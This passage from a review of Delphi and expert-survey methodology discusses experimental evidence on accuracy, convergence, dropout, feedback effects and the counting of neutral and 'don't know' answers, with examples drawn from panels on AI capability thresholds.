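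The face-to-face groups talked until they agreed on an answer. Members of the nominal groups made private estimates, discussed them and then privately estimated again. Delphi panellists answered twice by computer, seeing everyone's estimates and comments between rounds, along with the mean, median and standard deviation. In the prediction markets, members traded contracts that paid out according to the correct percentage, so the final price was the group's estimate.

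The table gives the average errors and the gains over the same people's earlier estimates, both in percentage points. Members of the face-to-face groups made no earlier estimates, and only six of the 11 market groups did.

| Method | Average error | Gain over individuals' first estimates | Gain over the mean of those estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 |
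| Prediction market | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 | not available | not available |

The four methods did not differ significantly in average error. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two of the ten questions and never significantly worse. The prediction markets were significantly worse than meetings on three questions. Graefe and Armstrong had consulted eight researchers in advance, most of whom had experience with prediction markets. On balance, these researchers ranked the markets second, behind Delphi.

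The last two columns matter more when choosing between a Delphi and a single-round survey. The final Delphi answer was 3.6 points closer to the truth than the typical panellist's first estimate, but only about half a point closer than the mean of those estimates. Roughly 85% of the improvement therefore came from averaging, which a single-round survey also allows. Feedback and revision account for at most the remaining 15% or so.

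Even Delphi's half-point gain over simple averaging is doubtful. It was the only such gain that was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from a single question, on motor vehicle production, and Delphi did slightly worse than the simple average on three of the ten questions. The comparison was also between the *mean* of the first estimates and the *median* of the second. As the five-expert example showed, switching from the mean to the median can change a group's error even if nobody changes their mind.

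The students' impressions did not reliably indicate how accurate their groups were. Delphi panellists reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their group's answers. Nominal-group members were the most satisfied with the process, though their results were not significantly better than simple averaging.

Nominal groups follow the same sequence as the IDEA protocol, so experiments on them are indirect evidence about it. Rowe and Wright list six experiments that compared nominal groups with Delphi. Nominal groups did better in two, Delphi in one, and the other three found no notable difference. Discussion lets people question each other's reasons immediately, but it also gives more influence to whoever speaks most fluently. On this evidence, neither effect clearly outweighs the other.

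### Sackman's objections and the replies to them

In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for RAND, Sackman (1974) argued that experiments of this kind could not justify Delphi. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies, compared usual practice with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires, and advised governments and companies to drop the method until experiments had shown it to be sound.

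Sackman's main objection to RAND's evidence was that almanac questions and long-range forecasts have almost nothing in common except that people can hold opinions about both. The population of a city is already settled, while the events in a forecast may depend on decisions nobody has made yet. Sackman also thought the few attempts to check real Delphi forecasts were unsound, since one of them relied on pooled opinion to decide what had happened.

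Dalkey reported in 1969 that forecasts of economic, technological and other events in other RAND experiments had behaved much like answers to almanac questions in their distribution, their convergence and the relative accuracy of individuals and groups, though he wanted better-controlled tests. Graefe and Armstrong cite contrary evidence from Wright and Ayton (1986), who studied how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. That work suggested that results from general-knowledge questions do not carry over to forecasts, because the uncertainty is of a different kind.

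Sackman also objected that answers stop being independent once panellists have seen each other's, so standard statistical tests no longer apply. This is right for any test that treats 20 second-round answers as 20 separate observations, but it applies less to experiments that compare whole groups. Graefe and Armstrong, for example, had 11 Delphi groups that never saw one another's answers, and they counted each group as one observation.

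Sackman also complained that RAND's results were unreliable, but he misread the evidence. He cited correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 and attributed them to answers that feedback had already influenced. Dalkey gave those figures for the first round, before any feedback, and they measure how consistently individual students did well or badly across different questions. Dalkey found that the reliability of a group's median, a separate measure, rose steadily with the size of the group.

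In a study by McLoughlin (1969), two groups of experts separately forecast the dates of the same 55 events. For events they expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. Defenders of Delphi called this highly consistent. Sackman replied that it implied a margin of about seven years either way, which is a lot for events expected within some 20 years. A developer that wanted to know whether a dangerous capability was two years away or nine would learn little from a panel with that margin.

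Sackman demanded more experiments, and 12 of the 16 studies in Rowe and Wright's tally appeared after his report. They are evidence against the claim that nobody has tested Delphi, but many of them repeat the weakness Sackman identified, because researchers continued to rely on students and almanac questions. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with Rowe and Wright's review, notes that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions.

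Some of Delphi's critics think the experiments tested a poor version of it. In *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991) argued that anonymity and structure may remove some of the harm that groups do, but that the limited feedback usually given prevents members from learning from each other. On this view, the small gains in the laboratory are to be expected, and richer feedback could produce larger ones. Rowe and Wright's experiment with reasons as feedback supports this, but many more like it are needed to show how much larger the gains could be.

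### From students to AI experts

Rowe and Wright expect experts to resist feedback unless they can see its value. A Delphi of AI experts could therefore be less effective than one of students if the experts see only a median. It could also be more effective, if the experts who keep their original answers are the best informed. The panels of computing staff and naval personnel improved only within their own fields, which supports the second possibility, but Rowe and Wright describe the evidence on expertise as slight.

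Expertise on a capability threshold is also hard to define. Someone who evaluates AI models may know how well a model answers virology questions but not which step of growing a virus most beginners fail at, while a virologist may know about the step but not the model. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to help much more when, as here, each person knows something useful that the others don't than on their own study's questions, where the students all drew on similar knowledge. If that is right, their half-point gain understates what a well-chosen AI panel could achieve. But if the experts have all read the same few evaluation reports, they are closer to Sniezek's panellists, who did not improve.

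Organisers of an AI panel can rarely score its answers, so they need some other sign of which ones to trust. In the first-round data, Dalkey found that the group's error was smaller when the answers were close together and when the students' average rating of their own competence on the question was high. On 15 questions where both were true, the group's median was typically off by about 15%. However, the individuals who rated themselves highly were no more accurate as a group than all the students together.

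Dalkey and Brown then tested short-range predictions with eight groups of about 20 students and graduates in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971). Both signs were more closely related to accuracy for the predictions than for almanac questions. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI, although Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict their panel's performance. Organisers who use the spread as a guide should take it from the first round, before feedback has narrowed it.

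Laboratory panels also avoid the dropout that occurs in real panels of busy experts. Students who sit in one room for an hour all finish, so researchers can compare the same people at the start and the end. Sackman cites a study by Bedford (1972) in which the people who left a Delphi were considerably more critical of it than those who stayed. If sceptics leave a panel on AI thresholds between rounds, its median can move and its spread can narrow without anyone changing their mind.

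None of the experiments tested value judgements, so they can support using a Delphi to estimate how much a model helps a novice, but not using one to decide how much help is too much. Graefe and Armstrong expected group pressure to be stronger where values and emotions are involved, which would make anonymity more useful.

The students also had no stake in the answers beyond a small prize. Sackman describes a Delphi from the early 1970s that did concern a safety threshold. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was using the method to seek agreement for the US government on a safe level of asbestos in workplace air, with options from two to 30 fibres per cubic centimetre. According to press reports that Sackman quotes, all but one of the panel's health experts had worked as paid consultants for the asbestos industry or had received research funding from it. The exception, Dr Selikoff, asked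 why anyone was guessing at the effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

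## Whether experts converge, and what makes them change their answers

Organisers usually can't check a panel's answers to a live policy question against a true value, but they can record who changed which answers. In most of the panels researchers have examined this way, answers moved somewhat closer together after feedback. The reason is harder to establish, because the spread can narrow through persuasion, conformity, dissenters leaving, or organisers changing the questionnaire.

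### An experiment with invented results

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, gave a panel false group figures to test whether such figures alone can change people's answers. The panellists were 21 transport planners taking a class together. Over four rounds, they rated the importance of nine goals for a proposed transport link on a nine-point scale.

After the first round, the organisers showed the panel a histogram and a mean for each of the nine goals. The figures for eight goals were genuine. For the other, keeping construction and operating costs low, they altered the histogram so that the panel seemed to care much less about costs than it did. They chose this goal because the panel already largely agreed on it, and they expected the altered histogram to surprise most members.

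A number of panellists moved towards the false mean, rather than ignoring the figures or exaggerating their own view to drag the mean back. At least eight of the 21 (38%) must have changed their rating to produce the second-round histogram. For the other goals, where the feedback was genuine, the equivalent minimum was never above 29%.

The organisers then showed the panel its real second-round ratings. By the third round, most of the movement had reversed, and the ratings stayed slightly below their first-round levels. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that panellists saw the group apparently returning to their own original positions and no longer felt that they disagreed with it.

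This result comes from one goal in one small class, and the panellists saw no written reasons alongside the false figures. But the figures contained no information about transport, so the panellists who changed their answers did so because of what they believed the others thought.

In a questionnaire at the end, panellists whose third-round ratings matched the most common answer tended to be less satisfied with the process and to report learning less from the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues feared that anonymity had encouraged panellists to "capitulate, but only on paper", and that they might later return to their original views. If a regulator relied on such a panel's agreement to support a threshold, that support could be gone by the time the threshold took effect.

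### Who changes, and in which direction

Personality and expertise predict opinion change less well than one might expect. Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975) ran a three-round Delphi with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, and compared those who scored highest and lowest on a test of dogmatism. The dogmatic group changed significantly more answers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They reasoned that dogmatic people look to authority, and the group's median was the only authority available. In the second round, the dogmatic students changed fewer answers on subjects where they counted as experts, such as class sizes and teachers' salaries, than on other subjects.

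Whether students changed an answer depended more on where it stood relative to the group's answers. In the second round, for every type of question, more than half of the students whose answers were outside the group's interquartile range changed them, compared with fewer than a third of those whose answers were inside it.

Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) studied majority influence, expertise and confidence together in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*. According to the summary in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016), experts tended to change their answers less, though this may depend on the type of feedback, and people with minority opinions were more likely to drop out.

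The largest of these studies, *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2021), combined five separate three-round Delphis. In total, 628 mental health experts answered all three rounds. They judged whether each category in a series was relevant, and saw what percentage of the panel had called it relevant.

When that figure was 75% or more, opinion moved further towards the group's view in the third round. When it was below 75%, opinion tended to move away from the group's view, and agreement fell. Neither the experts' personal characteristics nor professional backgrounds had a significant effect. The split at 75% suggests that feedback does not always bring experts closer together. A weak majority may show doubters that others share their doubts. A Delphi could therefore widen a disagreement over an AI threshold that began at 60% support.

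Panellists may also be more likely to shift towards a group figure if they find it credible, as Bardecki argues (cited by Brookes and colleagues). If so, a virologist might give less weight to a median drawn mostly from software engineers than to one drawn from other virologists.

### Randomised trials in medical panels

Medical researchers have tested this by randomly assigning panellists to different kinds of feedback. They ran most of these trials while developing core outcome sets, the agreed minimum lists of results that every clinical trial of a treatment should report. Patients and health professionals rate how important each item is. Nobody can look up the correct list, so these panels resemble a panel on AI thresholds more closely than the almanac experiments do.

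Brookes and colleagues ran three such trials, on colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction, and the information patients should receive before surgery for oesophageal cancer. Panels of patients and professionals rated items from 1 to 9 in two rounds. Before the second round, half of the panellists saw only their own group's first-round scores, while the other half saw both groups' scores, shown separately. Between 164 and 259 people completed both rounds of each study.

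*A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, 2018), a study of prostate cancer, added a third arm in which panellists saw one set of scores for patients and professionals combined. Of the 174 people who rated the 79 outcomes in the first round, 158 rated them again in the second.

In all four studies, a group kept an item if at least 70% of its members rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or lower. The table shows how often patients and professionals made the same decision about an item after the second round. It also shows how much the standard deviation of all their scores fell between rounds, averaged over the items.

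| Study | Feedback | Same decision by patients and professionals | Fall in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | Own group | 65% | 0.34 |
| Colorectal | Both, separately | 74% | 0.51 |
| Breast | Own group | 82% | −0.04 (a rise) |
| Breast | Both, separately | 94% | 0.05 |
| Oesophageal | Own group | 65% | 0.19 |
| Oesophageal | Both, separately | 78% | 0.45 |
| Prostate | Own group | 92% | 0.22 |
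| Prostate | Both, separately | 90% | 0.20 |
| Prostate | Both, combined | 84% or 87% (the paper gives both) | 0.14 |

In the three trials by Brookes and colleagues, seeing the other group's scores brought patients and professionals closer together. The two figures for oesophageal cancer are not fully comparable, because the own-group figure covers 29 items and the other covers 51. In the breast study, however, scores hardly converged in either arm, and they spread out very slightly among people who saw only their own group's scores.

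MacLennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the three arms of their prostate trial. They think this may be because patients and professionals agreed on 84% to 91% of outcomes before any feedback, which left little to reconcile. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the breast panel also began with 91% agreement, though by a looser rule, and feedback still made a difference there. The prostate trial was also small, with only about 15 professionals in each arm.

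In the trials by Brookes and colleagues, the kind of feedback panellists saw did not affect how often they changed their scores. The oesophageal professionals changed their scores on more than three-quarters of the items, and the other groups on about half. The average change was between 0.76 and 1.67 points on the nine-point scale. The final scores did differ with the kind of feedback. Depending on the study and the group, between 3% and 22% of items would have stayed on the list under one kind but not the other.

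Some of these differences look like deference. In the first round of the colorectal study, patients gave "passing blood" a mean score of 7 and professionals gave it 5. Among patients who then saw both scores, 55% rated it essential, compared with 79% of those who saw only the patients' score. The number of lymph nodes removed during surgery showed the opposite pattern. Professionals rated it higher than patients did, but patients who saw the professionals' score were less likely to call it essential (56% against 74%). Brookes and colleagues could not explain this. Some of it may be chance, because each arm had only about 40 patients.

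Two other trials that Brookes and colleagues describe also varied the feedback. Campbell and colleagues (1999) showed doctors and health-service managers either their own group's ratings or the whole panel's, and the two arms accepted different indicators of the quality of care. Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some panellists only reasons and others reasons with summary statistics. People changed their opinions to the same degree in both arms, but those who saw only reasons agreed less at the end. Statistics seem to give everyone the same figure to move toward, while reasons can lead people to different answers. This fits Rowe and Wright's finding that people who received only reasons changed their forecasts less, but more often for the better.

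### The reasons panellists give

Organisers can also ask people why they changed an answer. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, did so in three Delphis on outcomes for anal, stomach and prostate cancer. The prostate cancer panel was the one that MacLennan and colleagues had used. Of the 967 people who completed two rounds, between 84% and 97% in each study changed at least one score, and 60% to 90% of panellists moved at least one outcome across a boundary between "not important", "important" and "critically important".

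Panellists gave 2,298 reasons, of which the researchers could classify 2,068. The most common was having had time to reflect (23%), followed by "vicarious thinking" (21%), or trying to judge an outcome from someone else's standpoint. About two-thirds of the reasons in that second category, or roughly 14% of all those classified, explicitly mentioned other panellists' scores. Professionals mentioned patients' scores more often than patients mentioned professionals'.

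These figures suggest that much of the change in a Delphi would happen without feedback, but they probably understate the group's influence. Giving a reason was optional, and people who followed the majority may not have noticed they were doing so, or may not have wanted to write it down. The histogram may also have influenced people who reported having "had time to reflect".

The share of reasons for changing an answer that mentioned time to reflect was higher in studies with longer gaps between rounds: 16% in the anal cancer study (four weeks), 25% in the stomach cancer study (eight weeks) and 38% in the prostate cancer study (19 weeks). Fish and colleagues acknowledge that three studies that differ in many other ways cannot establish a link, but they recommend that organisers report the interval.

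Another 8% of the reasons, all from patients, concerned personal experience, such as a change in the patient's own health. Events outside the survey could also change answers on an AI panel. If a developer released a much more capable model between rounds, the experts might all move in the same direction, and the organisers might mistakenly attribute the shift to the feedback.

### How answers can narrow without persuasion

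A panel can appear to converge even if nobody on it changes their mind. Suppose 40 experts consider whether developers should halt training once a model can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the organisers define consensus as 75% agreement. In the first round, 28 agree and 12 do not. Eight people then drop out, and everyone who remains gives the same answer as before. If all eight were among the 12 who did not agree, agreement rises from 70% to 87.5%, which counts as consensus.

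| | Agree | Do not agree | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Dropped out | 3 | 5 | |
| Second round | 25 | 7 | 78% |

The panel has passed the consensus threshold only because people dropped out. This can happen even if most of the dropouts aren't dissenters. If four people from each side had dropped out, 24 of the remaining 32 (75%) would agree, because the smaller side would have lost a third of its members and the larger side only a seventh.

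Losing a fifth of the panel between rounds is not unusual. In the three Delphis that Fish and colleagues studied, 9%, 19% and 31% of panellists left after the first round. The number of outcomes that met the rule for consensus rose in all three, from 9 to 13, 12 to 14 and 11 to 13. Fish and colleagues take these increases as support for using a Delphi instead of a single questionnaire when the aim is to build consensus. But the stomach cancer study had the highest attrition, and its gain of two outcomes out of 56 could be due to some panellists leaving as well as others changing their minds.

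Extreme answers also tend to move towards the middle when the same person answers a question again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. People's answers vary a little from day to day, and an extreme answer is more likely than a typical one to reflect a slip, a misreading or a passing mood.

Regression to the mean does not always narrow the spread of the whole panel. Suppose nine experts all think the chance of some event is about 50%, but on any given day each is equally likely to write 40, 50 or 60%. In the first round, three choose each figure. If all nine answer again, most of those who said 60% will give a lower figure, but others will move up to replace them, and on average the spread stays the same.

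If only the six experts at 40% and 60% reconsider, we can expect two of them to land on each of the three figures. That leaves five experts at 50% and two at each extreme, which cuts the variance by a third. The classical Delphi design comes close to this, because organisers press only the outliers to defend or revise their answers. The spread can also fall if everyone answers more carefully the second time.

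Some of the evidence on conformity is ambiguous. Scheibe and colleagues found that panellists whose ratings were further from the most common one were more likely to move towards it in the next round. Group pressure would produce that pattern, but so would regression to the mean. Regression less easily explains why panellists moved towards an invented mean. It also less easily explains why large majorities grew in the study by Barrios and colleagues, since unusually high percentages should have drifted down.

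Organisers may also change the items themselves. If "developers should halt training" becomes "developers should consider halting training", more people will agree, but to a weaker claim. Removing items once they reach consensus has a subtler effect, because experts can't change their answers to them in later rounds. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits and harms of open notes in mental health*, asked experts about patients' access to their own psychiatric records. The panel shrank from 70 people to 56 and then 52. In the second round, the first with rating scales, it reached consensus on 22 of 88 items. To save the experts time, the organisers asked again only about the other 66. The panel then reached consensus on 43 of those, for a total of 65.

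Under this procedure the total can only rise, because items that reach consensus are not rated again. Suppose a questionnaire has 80 borderline items, each with an even chance of meeting the consensus rule whenever the panel rates it. About 40 will qualify in the first round. If the organisers set those aside and repeat the rest, about 20 more will qualify, and the study will report consensus on 60 of 80 items although no opinion has shifted. Few real questionnaires consist entirely of borderline items, and the experts in the study by Blease and colleagues saw the panel's median, so some of the 43 probably reflect real movement, but the published totals do not show how many.

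### How to tell the causes apart

The simplest check for attrition is to recalculate the first-round result using only the experts who also answered in the last round. In the 40-expert example, the 32 who stayed already had 78% agreement in the first round, so their agreement did not rise. Organisers can also include the dropouts' last recorded answers in the final count, which returns the figure to 70%. If one method shows consensus and the other does not, the result depends on who left.

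Barrios and colleagues analysed only experts who had answered every round, so changes in the results could not come from people dropping out. The experts who stayed may still differ from those who left. MacLennan and colleagues compared 13 dropouts with the people who remained and found similar average scores, 6.0 and 5.8. That is mildly reassuring, but two groups can have the same average over 79 outcomes and still disagree sharply about individual ones.

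A study can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of answering again only if some panellists repeat the survey without seeing the group's results. RAND did this with students in the 1960s. None of the four medical trials above included such a group, so they show that different kinds of feedback produced different results, but not how many of the changed scores were due to feedback. A group without feedback would be especially useful on an AI panel that runs for months. News of a new model would reach both groups, so any difference in how their answers changed would be the effect of the feedback.

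A stability test shows whether the panel's answers are still changing. In the version that Scheibe and colleagues proposed, organisers count how many people chose each point on the scale in two successive rounds and add up the differences. They halve the total, because each person who changes their answer lowers one count and raises another, and then divide by the size of the panel. For one of the nine transport goals, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12, equivalent to six people out of 21, or 29%. Between the second and third rounds they added up to four, equivalent to two people, or 10%.

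Scheibe and colleagues treated a goal as stable if the change between rounds was below 15%. They had noticed that about 15% of panellists changed their answers between rounds even when they already held the most common one, and they regarded this as background noise. By the third round, eight of the nine goals were stable, three of them only just. On the ninth, the appearance of the new link, the change grew from 24% to 33%. In a six-round experiment, *The Delphi Technique* (1986) found that groups' decisions became stable after the fourth round.

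The 15% limit has no basis in statistical theory, and the test misses experts who swap answers. If one expert moves from 3 to 8 and another from 8 to 3, the histogram stays the same. The test also cannot show why a panel has settled. But it lets organisers stop when a panel is firmly split and report the split as a finding.

Researchers could run all of these checks, except the one that needs a group without feedback, on data that most Delphis already collect. Publications often omit even the basic details. Fish and colleagues cite a 2019 review of core outcome Delphis that could not analyse the effect of the time between rounds because too few studies had reported how long it was.

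### Whether the pressure is overstated

Some expert panels change their answers very little between rounds. In *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed?* (Abu El Kheir-Mataria, El-Fawal and Chun, 2023), 30 experts from universities, governments, UN agencies and other organisations rated 72 statements on a seven-point scale over three rounds. The average scores barely changed between the first and second rounds, and only one panellist changed any scores after the second. The panel ended without consensus on 15 statements. The researchers concluded that the experts were confident in their answers.

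On this view, seeing the group's averages sways experienced professionals less than worries about conformity suggest. The medical panels offer some support, since most groups left about half of their scores unchanged and relatively few people cited the group's results as a reason for changing. The transport planners also mostly went back to their original ratings once the false figures were gone.

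Experts do not always keep their answers out of conviction. An expert rating 72 statements for the third time can finish fastest by keeping every score, and a sixth of the global health panel did not return the last questionnaire. Bolger and Wright also concluded that anonymity does not remove all the pressure to agree.

A panel's verdict can change even when most of its members keep their answers. Organisers who apply a cut-off reduce a gradual scale of opinion to a yes or a no, so a few experts near the cut-off can decide the result. If nobody had left the 40-expert panel, two experts changing their answers would have been enough to raise agreement from 70% to 75%.

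## How "don't know" and neutral answers are offered and counted

Organisers who apply a cut-off for consensus, such as 75% agreement, have to decide how to count experts who choose the neutral answer, "neither agree nor disagree", or "don't know" if the questionnaire offers it. Leaving either group out of the calculation raises the percentage who agree, sometimes by enough that a divided panel meets the cut-off.

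### What the two answers can mean

Suppose five experts choose the neutral answer to the statement "developers should halt training once a model can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure", each for a different reason. The first is an economist who knows nothing about laboratory work. The second has read the evidence and finds the arguments for and against equally strong. The third would support a halt only if competitors stopped too. The fourth can't tell whether "halt" means for a month or permanently. The fifth has reached question 60 and wants to finish the survey.

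Only the second expert belongs in the middle of the scale, but the economist, who has no opinion on the statement, can also truthfully say that they neither agree nor disagree with it. "Don't know" is ambiguous too. Krosnick and Fabrigar (1997), as summarised in Wetzelhütter's *Scale-sensitive response behavior*, found that people also choose it because they have mixed feelings, don't understand the question, are unsure what the points on the scale mean, or want to save effort.

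### Experiments with the public

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. People who have no opinion may invent one if the option is missing, but people who do have an opinion may choose "don't know" to avoid the work of expressing it. Researchers call the second behaviour satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough.

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) compared the two explanations using nine experiments from three household surveys. People with the least education were the most attracted to a no-opinion option. Offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest, which supported the satisficing explanation. Many survey organisations have since followed the researchers' advice not to offer it.

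Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the test online, asking 4,810 US adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, and a random half also saw a "don't know" option. People without the option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. People who had it chose "don't know" or skipped 15% of the time (2,868 responses). On the estate tax, 38.5% of them chose "don't know". Letting people skip questions is therefore a poor substitute for a "don't know" option.

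The option lowered average support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of all respondents, so whether a policy has a majority can depend on whether the option is offered. Among people who took a side, however, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant. People who knew little about politics were the exception. Among those in this group who took a side, support for keeping the estate tax was about 50% without the option and 39% with it.

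Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) studied the neutral answer, which the two experiments above did not examine, in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*. Interviewers met 3,113 people in Britain face to face and asked each of them one question, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. The printed answer card did not include "don't know", but interviewers recorded it if people volunteered it. They then asked everyone who had chosen the neutral answer why.

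Only 16%, 13% and 25% of the people who gave a middle answer, depending on the question, reported an opinion "right in the middle". Most of the others had no opinion. After the researchers also classified the explanations people gave in their own words, they counted between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the middle answers as hidden "don't knows".

In an earlier study, Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) concluded that people who chose the midpoint belonged there. They asked these people a follow-up question about which way they leaned, and using the answers did not make the results more valid. But the researchers did not consider whether people were choosing the midpoint to avoid admitting that they had no opinion.

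People who chose the middle answer when they meant "don't know" reported more interest in the subject than people who said "don't know", although the difference for nanotechnology narrowly missed statistical significance. Sturgis and colleagues think people who feel they ought to have an opinion are embarrassed to admit that they don't. Laziness would not explain the link with interest.

In a second experiment with 2,084 people, adding "don't know" to the card raised the share of "don't know" answers to the question on the European Commission by seven percentage points. It did not change how often people chose the middle answer to that question or to the one on modified food.

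Wetzelhütter found the opposite in an online survey of 1,282 students at an Austrian university, who rated their satisfaction with student participation. Adding "don't know" to a scale with a middle option reduced the share of answers in the middle by 7 to 17 percentage points. The reduction was greater among students who had not voted in student elections and so probably knew less about the subject.

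The results may differ because the students had no interviewer to impress. The middle option in their survey also had only an emoji or no label, which may have made it less attractive to people without an opinion. Expert surveys are usually online, like Wetzelhütter's, but tend to use the "neither agree nor disagree" wording that some people without an opinion chose in Britain. Organisers who want to know what neutral answers mean should therefore ask the respondents who gave them, even if the survey also offers "don't know".

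The share of "don't know" answers also indicates how confident the other respondents are. Across 161 survey questions, Graham found in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) that this share could explain about half of the variation in the remaining respondents' confidence. Organisers who omit the share from their results therefore hide a sign that the other answers may be weakly held.

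### Whether experts behave differently

These experiments tested members of the public, and Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which many people would have no opinion. A virologist is more likely to have an opinion about viruses, but a survey on AI thresholds may also ask the virologist about computer security, law and competition between companies.

There is little direct evidence on how experts use these options. *Using "Don't Know" Responses in a Survey of Oncologists Regarding Medicinal Cannabis* describes interviews with five cancer specialists to test a draft questionnaire. On several questions, the specialists said they had limited experience with medicinal cannabis, because of the law where they worked or because they didn't know enough about it. The researchers then added a "don't know" option to three single questions and three sets of questions. The interviews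 show that a small pilot can reveal which questions fall outside specialists' knowledge, though they can't show how often specialists hide their ignorance.

Experts may also have a stronger motive than the public to avoid answering "don't know". The theoretical model in *I Don't Know* shows that experts who care about seeming competent may be reluctant to admit uncertainty, even if someone can later check their predictions. This fits the finding that interested members of the public were more likely to hide that they didn't know. A Delphi's anonymity only partly removes this motive, because the organisers can often still see who gave which answer.

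### An example with 120 experts

Suppose 120 experts respond to the statement about halting training. Eighteen strongly agree, 42 agree, 29 are neutral, 12 disagree, 3 strongly disagree and 16 don't know. However the organisers count, 60 experts agree or strongly agree. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), the answers coincidentally also add up to 60 (36 + 42 − 12 − 6).

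| How the organisers count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among everyone | 60 of 120 | 50% |
| Agreement without the "don't knows" | 60 of 104 | 57.7% |
| Agreement without the "don't knows" or neutrals | 60 of 75 | 80% |
| Mean without the "don't knows" | 60 ÷ 104 | 0.58 |
| Mean with each "don't know" counted as zero | 60 ÷ 120 | 0.50 |

If the organisers require 75% agreement, the statement passes only if they leave out both the "don't know" and the neutral answers. All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 80% is the share of supporters among experts who took a side, which is useful for judging whether supporters outnumber opponents. Reporting that "80% of experts support a halt" would be misleading, because half of the panel did not support one.

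The 57.7% figure is a common compromise that treats a neutral answer as a position and "don't know" as the absence of one, which makes sense only if the two groups differ. If three-quarters of the neutrals (22 people) actually meant "don't know", removing them as well would raise agreement to 60 of 82, or 73%. If nine-tenths (26 people) did, agreement would be 60 of 78, or 77%, and the statement would pass. Those proportions come from the British interviews and are probably too high for experts, but nobody can check this from the answers alone.

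Counting a "don't know" as zero gives an expert who has no information the same score as one who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced, and it pulls the mean towards the middle.

Organisers can avoid choosing a favourable count by fixing the counting rule before they see the answers. If they also publish all six numbers, readers can apply a different rule.

In a single-round survey, the organisers have only these answers and any comments or follow-up answers they collected with them. In a Delphi, they can ask the 45 experts who took no side to explain why. They can then define "halt" for those who found it unclear, split the statement in two for those whose support depends on what competitors do, and give evidence to those who lacked it, before putting the question to everyone again.

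For agreement to reach 75% of the full panel, 30 of the 45 would have to change their minds and support a halt, assuming nobody else changed theirs. If all 16 of the "don't knows" supported a halt, agreement would rise to only 63%.

If a panellist moves from "don't know" to agreement after seeing only the group's percentages, they may just be copying the group, and the change adds little evidence. The change means more if the panellist has also read an argument and can explain why it was convincing. Organisers could report how many of the experts who agree in the last round began without a position.

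### What Delphi organisers do with these answers

Some organisers put an "unable to score" option beside the scale. Panellists can then skip items they know nothing about without using the midpoint, and the organisers calculate agreement from the remaining scores. The drawback is that the number of experts behind each result varies. If 12 members of a 20-person panel score an item and nine of them support it, the organisers can report 75% agreement, although only 45% of the panel supported it.

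In *Which aspects facilitate the adherence of patients with low back pain*, Alt, Luomajoki and Luedtke (2023) asked 15 experts to judge what helps patients keep to their physiotherapy. The answer scale ran from "absolutely correct" to "wrong", with "don't know" in the middle. "Don't know" answers stayed in the total, which made it harder for an item to reach the 60% needed for acceptance.

Alt and colleagues' stated rule required more than 60% of the experts to reject an item before the panel excluded it, but the published results don't follow that rule. On whether a longer wait for an appointment matters, four experts agreed, five didn't know and six disagreed. The paper reports 73% for exclusion, which is possible only if the five "don't knows" count as rejections. If only the six who disagreed counted, the figure would be 40%, and the panel would have reached no consensus either way.

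Organisers can also leave out the neutral option. Rivero Gutiérrez and Samino García (2020), in *Omnichannel Strategy and Consumer Behavior in Distribution Channels*, gave 11 specialists in the Spanish eyewear trade a four-point scale with no neutral option, to make them form an opinion. This stops experts from using a neutral answer to avoid taking a position, but it also forces those who are undecided to pick a side.

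One of their items was whether independent shops should seek partnerships with central purchasing offices. The published mean and standard deviation imply that five experts chose 2 and six chose 3 in the last round. This spread was narrow enough to meet the study's rule for consensus, although the panel had split almost evenly between the two halves of the scale. The experts may have disagreed mildly, or most of them may have wanted a midpoint, which the scale lacked.

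Surveys can also let experts rate only items in their own field, and the 272-expert Delphi on AI risks arranged its ratings by field. This reduces guessing, but it works only if the items can be divided by field. For example, a question about whether a model could help a novice grow a virus belongs to both virology and AI evaluation, and experts in each may know only part of the answer. Dividing items this way also leaves fewer experts per item, and they may share the assumptions of their field.

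For factual questions and forecasts, organisers can ask for a probability distribution instead of a position. Suppose two experts both estimate that 50% of novices would complete a procedure with a model's help. One is fairly sure that the true figure is between 45% and 55%, while the other thinks it could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If each gave only a single figure, organisers couldn't tell that the first has a definite view in the middle and the second is close to "don't know".

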